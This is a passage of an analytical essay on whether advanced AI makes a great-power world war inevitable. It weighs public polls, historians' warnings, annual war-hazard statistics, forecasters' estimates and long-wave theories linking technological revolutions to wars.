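# Is world war inevitable in the transition to advanced AI, and would societies reorganise after it?

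## The fear, the argument behind it and the terms it uses

Some people expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to lead to a world war, after which the surviving societies will rebuild themselves on new lines. They think AI will change the balance of power between the strongest states so abruptly that those states will end up fighting. They base the second forecast, about rebuilding, on the large changes in taxation, government and international rules that followed earlier wars. Some of them regard the war as inevitable. Fear of a world war is far more common than the belief in both forecasts, though, and much of that fear has other causes.

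### Who fears a world war

In February 2026, Public First polled 10,289 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada, France and Germany for Politico, asking how likely a world war was within five years. In the United States, 46% answered "likely" or "very likely" (Polskie Radio, *Poll finds growing fears of World War III across western countries*, 2026), as did 43% in Britain. In March 2025 the figures were 38% and 30%, according to Politis' *Politico Poll*.

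The American share was the highest of the five, so no country had a majority that expected a world war. In the United States 25% called one unlikely, and the rest took neither side. In Germany 40% thought a world war unlikely and 23% thought it likely, according to *US, UK, French citizens see World War III coming*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. *The polls predict war within five years, but that is not likely*, a sceptical column in the Cyprus Mail, instead gives 40% as the share of Germans who expect the war. This is apparently a misreading, since Politis describes Germany as the one country where respondents on the whole thought war unlikely.

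Answers also depend heavily on the question. In 2025 the polling company YouGov asked about the next five to ten years, and between 41% and 55% of respondents in each country surveyed, including Germany, thought a world war was likely, according to Global News' *World War III imminent, many Americans and Europeans fear*. Public First asked about the next five years, and its figure for Germany that year was about 25%.

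Ipsos, another polling company, asks whether people agree that within 25 years we "could see" a world conflict between superpowers like the two world wars. That window is much longer and the statement much weaker, since a person can agree and still think such a war improbable. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 73% agreed across 33 countries, according to Ipsos' *Worry about possible worldwide conflict rises*. The average was 62% across 30 countries in Ipsos' *World Alliance, Conflict Views* (2025), and Ipsos (2026) put it at 64%. So the sharp rise that Public First measured between 2025 and 2026 is probably not part of a longer, steady increase.

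People who follow public affairs for a living do not seem calmer. In early 2026 the United Nations surveyed about 1,300 people from government, business, civil society, universities and international organisations on 28 global risks. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026), 76% expected a significant share of humanity to feel the effects of a large-scale war within seven years, and 36% expected this within twelve months. This is a broader category than world war, since a regional war can affect most of humanity through the price of fuel or grain.

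What the polls lack is any link to the argument about AI. Europeans in the Politico poll most often named Russia as the main threat to peace, and Canadians named the United States under Donald Trump. Ipsos did ask about AI in 2026, and 66% agreed that an AI-based defence system could become a threat to humanity, but that is a fear of losing control of a weapon. Nor does the fear seem to run deep enough to change what people will pay for. When Public First spelled out the cost in taxes, borrowing or cuts to other services, support for higher defence spending came to 28% in France and 24% in Germany, down from 40% and 37% a year before. (Some of those respondents may simply doubt that more weapons would help.)

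The Cyprus Mail columnist thinks the public is wrong and calls the chance of a world war within five years "very, very small", but he offers no calculation. He disagrees with the polls partly because he defines a world war as one that involves all the great powers and almost certainly nuclear weapons, while Public First's respondents may have had a smaller war in mind.

A great power is a state with the military and economic strength to fight any other state. A great-power war is one in which at least two great powers fight each other directly, and a world war is a great-power war that draws in most of the great powers. The war in Ukraine kills or injures up to a thousand soldiers a day by the columnist's count, but it is not a great-power war because Russia is the only great power fighting in it directly. The American war with Iran is not one either. A war between the United States and China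 over Taiwan would be a great-power war, and it would become a world war if most of the other great powers joined.

### The warnings from historians

Odd Arne Westad, a Cold War historian at Yale University, thinks the present looks more like the years before 1914 than like the Cold War. The Cold War set two ideological camps against each other. His book The Coming Storm (2026), as summarised in The Globalist's *2026 Looks Awfully Like 1914* (2026), argues that more powers compete today and that ideology divides them less.

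*A third world war is plausible. Here’s how to avoid one*, a review from The Economist in The Straits Times, gives more detail on the parallel. Before 1914 Britain and France feared a fast-industrialising Germany, while Germany suspected them of trying to encircle it and choke its growth. The United States and China now view each other in much the same way. Nationalism was rising then, as it is now. Leaders also blundered. After a Bosnian Serb murdered the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany assured Austria-Hungary of his support against Serbia and went on holiday, expecting a short war that few other countries would enter.

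Technology can make war more likely by leaving less time for diplomacy. Prussia beat France in 1870–71 by using railways to rush a huge army to the front before the French were ready. By 1914 each side knew that whoever mobilised faster would have the advantage, which left diplomats very little time. The reviewer suggests that nuclear weapons and AI could now shrink that time from weeks to minutes. Even if AI did not shift power from one state to another, two evenly matched states could go to war because neither dared to wait.

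Westad does not present the war as inevitable. He wants leaders to keep fast and secure lines of communication, meet regularly, and accept temporary compromises where sovereignty is at stake. Over Taiwan, for instance, the United States would promise not to support formal independence as long as China does not invade. A reviewer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, reads 1914 in the book as a warning, "not a projection of fate". Westad also thinks that today's leaders have tools their predecessors lacked, including international institutions and America's many alliances, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Can the US and China Avoid the Mistakes of 1914?*. But they may not use these tools well, and he has a low opinion of them as leaders.

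The same Economist review discusses The Next World War by Peter Apps, a Reuters journalist who puts the chance of another world war in the next decade at 30% to 35%. That estimate is alarming, but it still makes avoiding a world war about twice as likely as having one.

Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, is the one who puts AI at the centre. He is also the source of the label "Cold War 2.0" for the rivalry between the United States and China, according to Position Papers' *Setting the stage for another global conflict*. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among about five American companies and the other between the two countries. The superlative comes from the headline and the editors' introduction. Ferguson himself writes, more cautiously, that the history of AI has reached "what may be its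 most dangerous moment".

Ferguson's model is Henry Kissinger's 1957 book Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy. Kissinger's problem was that a threat to use strategic nuclear weapons was hard to believe because carrying it out risked annihilation. Ferguson wants someone to do the same kind of thinking for AI, and he calls for strategic doctrine and arms control of the sort that steadied the Cold War. The nuclear arms race was extremely dangerous, yet the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war against each other. Even if the AI race is more dangerous, it will not necessarily end in war.

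### The argument as five premises

None of these writers sets out the full view, so it helps to write it down as an argument:

1. Advanced AI will shift power between great powers quickly.
2. Quick shifts of power between great powers lead to major war.
3. Nuclear deterrence, the prevention of attack by the threat of nuclear retaliation, will not stop that war.
4. Societies reorganise after major wars.
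5. They would reorganise after this one.

"Advanced AI" in premise 1 can mean two things. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. The premise is more plausible for superintelligence, since a state that was the only one to have it might pull ahead in weapons, intelligence gathering and industry at once. If several states acquired AGI within months of each other, the balance of power might change little.

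AI systems in late 2026 fall short of a clear case of either. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Its Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. In Research acceleration (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still setting the priorities. Much skilled work is less well defined than those research tasks.

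Premise 2 resembles the "Thucydides Trap", the idea that a rising power and a ruling power tend towards war, and theories that link major wars to long cycles of technology. In premises 4 and 5, "reorganisation" means lasting change after a war in a society's taxes, property, institutions or government, or in the rules between states. It does not include repairing bridges or reopening factories.

Premises 1 to 3 support the forecast of war, and premises 4 and 5 support the claim that a reset would follow if war came. Predicting that both will happen requires all five. Either set of premises can fail without the other failing. If nuclear deterrence holds, there may be no war, but societies would still have changed after 1945. If war comes, premise 5 may be false because too little survives to reorganise.

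War is certain by this route only if all three of its premises are certain. Let p₁ be the probability of premise 1, p₂ the probability of premise 2 given premise 1, and p₃ the probability of premise 3 given both. The probability of war by this route is then p₁ × p₂ × p₃. If each is 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration, the product is about 0.51, even though each premise looks fairly safe. Including premises 4 and 5 at the same value lowers the result to about 0.33. This calculation covers only one route, however. A crisis over Taiwan could start a world war without any help from AI, so refuting premise 1 would not show that the world is safe.

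Westad accepts something like a weak form of premise 2, that a rising state and its nervous rivals can slide into war. But he puts much of the blame on mistrust, the number of competing powers and unclear aims, according to *The Growing Risk of Great Power War*, the notes to an interview by CSIS, a Washington research institute. In his account, rapid technological change makes matters worse but is not the root cause. He and Apps must both think that deterrence can fail, or their warnings would be pointless, but neither needs to claim that it will.

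Ferguson seems to take premise 1 for granted, since a race between superpowers matters most if the winner gains real power over the loser, though a race can also end in an accident that helps nobody. In appealing to arms control, he assumes that rivals can manage such a contest, which is hard to reconcile with a firm belief in premises 2 and 3. The case for alarm that these three make does not depend on premises 4 and 5, so evidence for the hoped-for reset has to come from elsewhere.

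### Certain, likely, or more likely because of AI

Discussions of this subject often confuse three claims. The strongest is that war is certain, meaning that no government's choice and no amount of luck would avert it. A weaker claim is that war is likely, meaning more probable than not. The third is that AI makes war more likely than it would otherwise be, which can be true even if war remains improbable. If AI raised the chance of a world war over some period from 2% to 6%, the risk would triple, but peace would remain by far the more probable outcome. That increase would still be a very good reason to act.

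The third claim also compares a future with advanced AI to the same future without it, so a rise in tension between 2025 and 2026 is evidence for it only if AI contributed to the rise. Ferguson's warning is mainly of this third kind. Apps's figure is well below "likely". Many of Public First's respondents chose "likely", but nobody asked them whether AI was the reason.

Predicting the reset is different from thinking it would be worth the war. The First World War reorganised societies, but it also killed tens of millions of people. It toppled four empires, including that of Wilhelm II, who had wanted a modest reorganisation of the Balkans to Germany's advantage. To decide whether the result was worth the war, one would have to weigh the deaths against the gains and ask whether the same gains could have come in peacetime. A record of what changed after 1918 can't settle that. A person can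 fully accept premises 4 and 5 and still think that preventing another world war matters more than almost anything else a government does.

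## How often great powers fight, and what inevitable would mean

We need to know how likely a great-power war is without AI to judge whether AI makes one certain, likely or only more likely. The usual measure is an annual hazard, the probability that a war of a given kind begins in a given year. Researchers estimate it by counting past wars, but they disagree about how well past rates apply today.

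### The annual hazard

Over the past 500 years, great powers have fought each other about twice per century. If the risk is the same every year, that is a 2% chance of such a war starting in any given year. The researcher Stephen Clare uses this figure in *Great power conflict*, a profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

If the hazard h stays the same and each year is independent of the last, the chance of n years without a war is (1 − h)ⁿ. On the usual count, no two great powers have fought since 1945. With a hazard of 2%, the chance of that peace lasting the 77 years to 2022 was 0.98⁷⁷, or about 21%, and the chance of it lasting to 2026 was about 19%.

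So the "long peace", as historians call the period since 1945, would be surprising if the hazard had stayed at 2%, which makes it some evidence, though not proof, that the hazard fell. If the hazard had dropped by four fifths after 1945, to 0.4%, the chance of 81 peaceful years would be about 72%, nearly four times the chance at 2%. Somebody who had thought the two hazards equally likely should now put almost 80% on the lower one. The statistician Pasquale Cirillo writes in *Forecasting* (2020) that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically", which is too strong for eight decades without a great-power war.

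The 2% is uncertain because it rests on only about ten wars. Ten wars in 500 years would not be very surprising if the true annual risk were 1.3% or 3%. The chance of peace from 1945 to 2026 would be about 35% at the lower rate and 8% at the higher. American and Chinese soldiers also fought each other in the Korean War, so if China was a great power in 1950, the long peace began in 1953. At 2% a year, that raises the chance of peace to 2026 only from 19% to 23%.

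A count of wars also leaves out the ones that nearly happened. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace near the North Pole. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and nuclear-armed American fighters to protect it. The pilot noticed his mistake and turned back before the fighters met. A count of wars treats 1962 and 1992 alike, as years of great-power peace. A constant hazard averages over years in which the risk was probably very different, and Clare himself says that the real risk varies.

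### What inevitable would mean

The chance of avoiding war for n years, (1 − h)ⁿ, shrinks towards zero as n grows, provided the yearly hazard h is constant and above zero, however small. A person who calls world war inevitable may mean only that war is certain in this limit, which is a weak claim. At 2% a year, a great-power war takes about 34 years to become as likely as not and about 148 years to become 95% likely. At 0.1% a year, it takes almost 700 years to become as likely as not.

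This also does not hold if the hazard keeps falling. A hazard that started at 2% and halved every 20 years would leave a 55% chance that the great powers never fought again. So war is not inevitable, even in the very long run, if states can keep lowering the risk, but nobody knows whether they can.

A forecast about AI concerns the next decade or two, and over that kind of period the size of the hazard makes an enormous difference:

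| Annual hazard | War within 10 years | War within 25 years | War within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4% | 10% | 33% |
| 2% | 18% | 40% | 87% |
| 6% | 46% | 79% | 99.8% |
| 26% | 95% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Even if AI tripled the annual risk of war to 6%, war within ten years would remain slightly less likely than peace. It would become more likely than not at about 6.7% a year. No annual risk below 100% makes war within a decade strictly certain, but if a 95% chance is close enough, the risk would have to be about 26% a year, thirteen times the rate at which such wars have occurred in the past. Anyone who calls war in the next decade inevitable because of AI has to explain why AI would increase the risk thirteenfold, when the past rate already includes the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars.

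A much smaller increase would be enough to support the claim that AI makes war more likely. If the annual chance of war rose from 2% to 3%, the ten-year chance would rise from 18% to 26%. The increase could also be temporary. If the annual chance rose to 10% for five years, while power was shifting between states, and then fell back, the chance of war in those five years would be 41% instead of 10%.

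### Whether war has declined

The 2% would be too high a starting point if war had already become rarer before AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in The Better Angels of Our Nature (2011) that it had. He compared estimates of war deaths over many centuries as a share of the world population at the time, and found a decline. He credits it largely to modern ways of reasoning and moral attitudes.

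Other writers credit the peace to nuclear deterrence, trade, democracy and international institutions. Democracies have almost never gone to war with each other, and their share of the world's countries has risen from under 10% in 1945 to about half. But democracy cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other, since only one of them was a democracy. The value of world exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014, which makes war more costly, but world trade was also at a record high just before war broke out in 1914.

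Alternatively, the risk of war may not have changed and the world may have been lucky. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, studied the wars between 1820 and 1945 and concluded that wars start at random, with the same probability every year, which statisticians call a Poisson process. Such a process produces long gaps and tight clusters without any special cause, so a long peace neither makes a war overdue nor shows that the danger has passed.

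*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) checks this against a much longer record, 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. It finds no trend in the gaps between the largest. In the last 500 years, where the records are better, large wars seem to have occurred at random and at a steady rate. The results held up when Cirillo and Taleb allowed for bad records by varying the death tolls between the lowest and highest estimates and leaving out some of the conflicts. But their list includes civil wars and mass killings by dictatorships, so it tests Pinker's broad claim more than any claim about great powers.

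They also object to measuring deaths against world population. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed about 13 million people by their middle estimate, when the world had about 240 million. Scaled to the world population of 2015, that is about 390 million deaths, compared with about 230 million for the Second World War scaled the same way. One such figure can make the distant past look far more violent than the twentieth century. The death toll is also doubtful, because scholars long estimated it from a tax census, and the rebellion may have left fewer officials to count people. Pinker's measure suits a person who wants to know their own risk of dying in a war, but it is a poor guide to how often governments start wars, which is the question here.

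Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, wrote Only the Dead (2019) partly in reply to Pinker, although he told 80,000 Hours that he had wanted Pinker to be right. He used the Correlates of War data, a standard catalogue of conflicts between states since 1816. His preferred measure was how often two states exchanged fire, relative to the number of pairs of states close enough and strong enough to fight. He then used statistical tests to look for dates when this rate changed by more than chance would explain.

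Braumoeller tested three meanings of "decline of war" and found a decline in only one, the rate at which states start conflicts. That decline came only at the end of the Cold War, during which the rate had been higher than in any period since the early nineteenth century except the world wars. He also criticised Pinker for offering no formal tests and for using a graph from an unpublished conference paper, where it was the only one of six graphs to show a decline.

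Braumoeller's data have a flaw that works against Pinker. For the years before 1920, they leave out any state that had fewer than 500,000 people or lacked senior diplomatic missions with Britain and France. That leaves 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European, while a broader catalogue lists 135. Europe had also just entered one of the most peaceful periods in its history, after two decades of war involving almost every state on the continent. Comparing the Europe of that period with the whole world in the late twentieth century could easily hide a real decline in war.

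Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, used the same catalogue to ask how unusual the long peace is. He took the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and counted a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939 (19 wars) and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003 (5 wars). Clauset then simulated alternative histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changed, keeping the year each war began but drawing its size at random from the real ones. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. About 11% contained a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began.

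The 62% is the chance of such a lull occurring anywhere in 180 years. People who credit the peace to nuclear weapons or the United Nations have a reason to expect a change at one particular date, and the chance of a random lull beginning at that date is lower.

Clauset also calculated how long the peace would have to last to count as a trend. If large wars continued at the slower post-war rate, it would take about 100 years from 2003 before 95% of the simulated histories were bloodier than the real one. With no large wars at all after 2003, it would take only a few decades less, and the war in Ukraine has almost certainly ruled out that scenario. The wait is so long partly because the sample has only 95 wars, few of them large. Failing to detect a change in such a small sample is weak evidence that nothing changed, and Clauset says he can rule out only a dramatic change.

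Some researchers do detect a change. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, searched several datasets for dates when the statistical pattern of battle deaths shifted. They found shifts around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others around the 1830s and 1994. Perhaps the decades of the world wars were an exception and the long peace is closer to normal. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) more simply compares the proportion of wars of a given size before and after a chosen date. It finds some evidence of a decline from 1947.

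Most of this work cannot show whether great-power war has become rarer, because it counts wars of every kind. If states fight about fifty wars a century and two of them are between great powers, great-power wars are 4% of the total, so they could disappear and the total would hardly change. Clauset suggests that growing peace among the European powers may have coincided with more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, leaving the world total level. War in general may well be as common as ever while great-power war has become rarer. Given eight decades without a great-power war, an annual risk somewhat below 2% seems the best guess for a world without advanced AI.

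### How large a war can become

Richardson also claimed that the sizes of wars follow a power law, meaning that small wars are very common and enormous ones are rare, but much less rare than most people would expect. The probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x raised to the power −α, so a smaller α means more giant wars. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset estimates α at 1.53. The chance of a war exceeding a given size is then proportional to that size raised to the power −0.53, so wars above a threshold ten times as high are only about 3.4 times as rare.

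Most familiar quantities, such as height, do not follow a power law. If Americans' heights did, with the same average as now, Clauset calculates that 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured a few hundred of these people would probably miss the giants and badly underestimate the average. Someone who judges the risk of war from a few peaceful decades can underestimate it for the same reason.

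Under Clauset's model, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, about 16.6 million, is 43% per century. That is between 5% and 6% per decade, or about a third of the 18% for a great-power war of any size. This is a rough base rate for a war on that scale, and it assumes that nothing changed after 1945.

Braumoeller calculated how likely a war is to escalate once it has passed 1,000 battle deaths, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), an article from his university. Such a war has about a 50% chance of proving as devastating to the combatants as the 1990 Iraq War, which killed 20,000 to 35,000 fighters. It has about a 2% chance of proving as devastating as the First World War, and about a 1% chance of surpassing every international war of the past two centuries. The 2% is a chance per war, and it matches the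 annual hazard only by coincidence. At fifty wars a century, the chance that at least one reaches the level of the First World War is about 64%.

Braumoeller measures how devastating a war is to the combatants by battle deaths relative to the population of the countries fighting, so a war can rank high without being a world war. The worst wars of the past two centuries on that measure were two South American ones, the Paraguayan War of the 1860s and the Chaco War of the 1930s. His odds are lower for absolute numbers of deaths. A given war has about a 1 in 100 chance of matching the roughly 10 million battle deaths of the First World War. He puts the chance of a war that kills more than 1% of the world's population in battle, at least 70 million people, at about 13% over a century.

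Braumoeller thinks that chance alone separates a small war from a catastrophic one. Leaders do not like to lose, so they keep escalating, and each step looks reasonable at the time. This fits the summer of 1914 quite well. But he treats all wars as equally able to grow, when a border clash between Belize and Guatemala has far less potential to grow than one between China and India. Two nuclear-armed states may also hold back where others would not. The odds that an average war will escalate are therefore a poor guide to any particular crisis between great powers, which could have much more room to escalate and much stronger reasons to stop.

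The very largest sizes raise a further problem. With α below 2, a power law has an infinite average, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the scale. If Y is the number of deaths, L the smallest number they count and H the world population, they replace Y with

φ(Y) = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L)).

The transformation φ barely changes the death toll Y for any war so far, but φ(Y) grows without limit as Y approaches the whole population. This makes it possible to apply the mathematics of unbounded extremes and then convert the answer back to deaths. The resulting average is at least 1.5 times the average in the historical record. The record understates the danger because the worst wars the distribution allows have not happened. This is still an extrapolation, and the real tail may well thin out faster than the model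 assumes.

A heavy tail raises the expected number of deaths from war without making war more likely. Even a small increase in the chance of war because of AI could therefore mean many more deaths on average, most of them in the few wars that got out of control.

### What forecasters expect

Clare's forecast to 2100, which uses the record up to 2022, gives some weight to both sides of the dispute over whether great-power war has become less likely. He started with 65% confidence that the annual hazard is still 2% and 35% confidence in a durable peace with a hazard four fifths lower. Updating on the 77 years without a great-power war reversed those weights, to 35% and 65%. This gives a 45% chance of at least one direct war between great powers by 2100. Starting with 80% confidence in the constant hazard gives 55%, and starting with 40% gives 35%, so the forecast depends moderately on his starting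 opinion.

In his later, undated profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare puts the chance of "some kind of war between great powers" before 2050 at about one in three, and considers anything from 10% to 50% reasonable for the coming decades. His earlier model would give only about 20% for a period of that length. He has apparently become more worried, and he cites worse relations between the United States and China, the invasion of Ukraine and competition over AI. Yet one in three by 2050 is roughly 1.5% a year, still below the historical rate.

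Five members of Samotsvety, a forecasting team, reviewed Clare's earlier work and put the chance of a direct great-power conflict this century much lower, at 23.5%. They considered, among other things, how nuclear weapons had changed the incentives. They gave a higher chance, 25%, to a war at least as bad as the Second World War. The two figures would be inconsistent if the second question covered only wars between great powers, but the forecasters said they had not known whether it did.

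Strategy specialists sound more alarmed. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, of 447 strategists and foresight practitioners from 72 countries in November and December 2025. More than 40% expected a world war, meaning a multifront conflict among great powers, within ten years. The share was 40% a year earlier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025). These respondents therefore did not share the sharp rise in fear that Public First found among the American and British public over roughly the same period.

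The 40% is the share of respondents who answered "yes", not the probability of a world war. If each respondent answers "yes" when they think a war more likely than not, the average probability could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The panel's judgement is also open to question. In the same survey, 58% expected China to have the world's leading economy by 2036, and two of the Atlantic Council's own economics staff replied that this was very likely wrong.

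Of the respondents who expected a world war, 43% thought it would probably start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea, 25% said Eastern Europe and 13% the Middle East. Of the panel as a whole, 58% expected AI to match or exceed human cognitive abilities at any task by 2036. Respondents could expect both a world war and AI this capable without thinking the two were closely connected.

Peter Apps's estimate of a 30% to 35% chance of world war within a decade works out at 3.5% to 4.2% a year. That is six or seven times the rate in Clauset's model for a war as deadly as the Second World War, but less than a fifth of the 26% a year that would make war within the decade nearly certain.

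## Whether technological revolutions are followed by major wars

At a 2% annual risk, great-power wars start about fifty years apart on average. Some scholars think the economy makes these wars recur at regular intervals, and a few of them think new technology drives this pattern. If those few are right, AI could bring on a war simply by being the next technological revolution. A technological revolution is the spread of a group of widely usable technologies, such as steam and railways, through an economy.

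### Growth that pays for wars

In the 1920s the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratieff described waves in prices that each lasted roughly 50 years. The term "Kondratieff wave" now often refers to technological change. *Kondratieff (K-) Waves in the Modern World System* defines it as a period of 50 to 60 years in which important innovations build up slowly and then a few leading industries grow fast.

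Joshua Goldstein, in *A War-Economy Theory of the Long Wave* (1991), links the waves to war by arguing that prosperity lets the great powers afford bigger wars. A big war then drains the world economy, and the powers cannot afford another on the same scale until it recovers, which takes decades. Production starts to rise 10 to 15 years before wars become more severe.

Goldstein counts ten such cycles between 1495 and 1975. He dated the waves by combining the turning points in prices that four earlier authors had proposed, and he marked the most severe and prolonged wars as peaks. In the first nine cycles, the peak war came near the end of a long rise in prices. The cycles lasted between 28 and 65 years, excluding the first and last, whose lengths he gives only in brackets. If wars started at random, with a 2% chance each year, the gaps between them would be much less regular: more than a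 quarter would be longer than 65 years and over two fifths shorter than 28. The regularity is therefore either real or a result of how Goldstein dated the cycles.

The dating probably explains much of it. Wars cause inflation, as Goldstein argues, so prices will peak near big wars whether or not the economy affects when those wars happen. There were also many wars to choose from. Goldstein's *Data Analysis 3* reprints the political scientist Jack Levy's list of 64 wars between great powers from 1495 to 1975. (This is far more than the ten or so wars used to calculate the 2% hazard, apparently because Levy includes small wars and counts the Thirty Years' War as four.) For example, Goldstein made the Franco-Prussian War the peak of the eighth cycle, although the Crimean War killed more of the great powers' soldiers.

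The Second World War does not fit the pattern, because it came only a generation after the First and at the start of an economic upswing instead of the end. Goldstein argues that this happened because the United States had joined the European powers' contest and paid for much of the war out of its new wealth. That may be true, but he needed a special explanation for the deadliest war on the list.

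He also tested the mechanism without using the dates of the waves. With yearly data from 1764 to 1935, he checked whether war deaths, world production, prices, wages and innovation could each be predicted from the previous fifteen years of the others. Production and war deaths helped predict each other. Innovation had no significant connection with any of the other variables, which he says may be because the data were poor. When he reran the test without innovation, higher production led to bigger wars, and bigger wars led to lower production.

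Goldstein's evidence therefore supports a link from prosperity to war, but not from technology. AI could still lead to war in the way he describes if it made the great powers much richer, though he would expect the effect to take a decade or more.

His forecasts have attracted attention because they cover the present. *The Past and the Future*, a chapter of his 1988 book *Long Cycles*, marks 2000 to 2030 as a "danger zone" for great-power war, with the greatest danger in the 2020s. He insisted that this was a projection of past patterns, not a prediction. In a later review, *The Predictive Power of Long Wave Theory, 1989-2004*, he found that the 1990s were as peaceful and prosperous as he had projected, and he moved the possible peak of war to the late 2020s.

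Goldstein's forecasts have been less accurate since then. He projected that inflation would start rising around 2005 and that growth would stay strong until about 2015. Instead, there was a financial crisis in 2008, and inflation stayed low in most rich countries until 2021. He had also switched his measure of war from battle deaths to American military spending, because great powers no longer fought each other directly. The switch is reasonable, but it means the success of his 1990s forecast is no evidence that he can predict when great powers will fight.

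### New industries and the struggle for leadership

Technology matters more in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), in which the political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson argue that waves of innovation come in pairs with a global war between them. One country jumps ahead in new industries, and its rise unsettles the existing order. Rival coalitions then fight for about a generation. The country that leads the winning side shapes the rules of world trade and enjoys another wave of growth, during which other states catch up and the process starts again. Britain, for example, led in cotton and iron before the wars of 1792 to 1815, and in railways and steam after them.

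The argument relies on the idea that a single dominant state keeps the peace. In *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, Rasler and Thompson assume that conflict becomes more likely as military and economic power spreads among several states.

Modelski and Thompson trace 19 waves back to Song dynasty China in AD 930, but they find only five global wars, which began in 1494, 1580, 1688, 1792 and 1914. The first eight waves had no global war, and since then one has followed every second wave. So even if the theory is right, a technological revolution is as likely as not to pass without a global war.

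The choice of dates is a more serious problem. *Revising a Long-term Perspective on Kondratieff Phenomena* includes a table in which the waves that follow the global wars start in 1494, 1580, 1688, 1792 and 1914, the same years in which the wars begin. The dates of the wars and the dates of the technologies are therefore not independent evidence, so it is no surprise that they match.

The choice of wars is also debatable. Modelski's five global wars include the two great wars against Louis XIV between 1688 and 1713 but not the Thirty Years' War, in which slightly more soldiers of the great powers died, about two million by Levy's figures. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, who also thinks that wars settle which state leads the world, includes the Thirty Years' War and leaves out the wars against Louis. Modelski leaves it out because he measures leadership by ocean-going navies, and the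 Thirty Years' War was mainly fought on land. But anyone studying when great powers fight has to count a land war this deadly.

Modelski (1995), in *The Evolution of Global Politics*, calls the phase of global war a "macrodecision" because it decides which state will lead. He dates the next one from 2026 to 2050. His five global wars started between 86 and 122 years apart, so on the same pattern the next would start between 2000 and 2036. He says the next decision need not be a war, and expects democracies to find a peaceful way of making it.

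Two theories put the danger in the 2020s, but they use many of the same wars and the same idea of fifty-year waves, so if one is wrong, the other is likely to be wrong too. Silverberg, in *When is a Wave a Wave* (2005), writes that after almost a century of discussion there is no scientific consensus that waves of any particular length stand out in economic and political history. Even *War Cycles*, which defends the idea of recurring patterns in war, concedes that "waves" or "tendencies" would be a better word than "cycles". Richardson's finding that wars start at random also counts against a fixed rhythm.

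### The popular versions

Many more people know this idea from William Strauss and Neil Howe's 1997 book The Fourth Turning. Their cycle lasts roughly 80 to 100 years and depends on generations; it does not require new technology. People who grew up in a crisis build strong institutions, their children rebel against those institutions, and trust then decays until a new crisis arrives, around the time few people remember the last one. The new crisis ends in a new order.

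Strauss and Howe find six completed crises in English and American history, from the Wars of the Roses to the Second World War. They chose them by interpreting the history of one culture, and the crises differ greatly in kind. The American Civil War was not a great-power war, and the Glorious Revolution of 1688 was mainly a change of government in Britain, although it brought the country into a European war. The First World War falls in their period of decaying trust, and the Napoleonic Wars fall mostly in a period of confidence and strong institutions. Because both wars are outside the periods of crisis, the theory is not much use for predicting world wars. Strauss and Howe expected the present crisis to end around 2026, and Howe has since moved the end to the early 2030s.

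Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, gives a more economic account in Principles for Dealing with the Changing World Order (2021). He argues that education and new technology make a country competitive, and it grows rich. Other countries start to save in its currency, and it borrows too much. Debt and inequality then weaken it while a rival rises, and the winners of the conflict between them design a new order. Dalio thinks a leading power typically rises and falls over about 250 years, and he tracks its course with an index that combines measures such as education, trade and military strength.

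Dalio looks at many countries, but his main cases are the Dutch, British and American empires, with China as the challenger. These include only two completed changes of leadership, from the Dutch to the British and from the British to the Americans. The second, the only modern one, happened during a world war, but Britain and the United States were allies in both world wars and did not fight each other over the change.

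Both books link the crisis to the new order that follows, so they appeal to people who expect a war and then a reorganised society. But six crises, or two changes of leadership, are so few that it is easy to find a story that fits them all.

### A test with independent dates

A fairer test would date the technologies without looking at the wars. In *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, Carlota Perez (2009) marks the start of each revolution by an event that opens up new possibilities, not by a war. The CIO Insight interview *Talkin' 'bout Information Revolutions* explains that two or three decades of installing the new technology follow, then a financial crash, and then a similar period of wider use.

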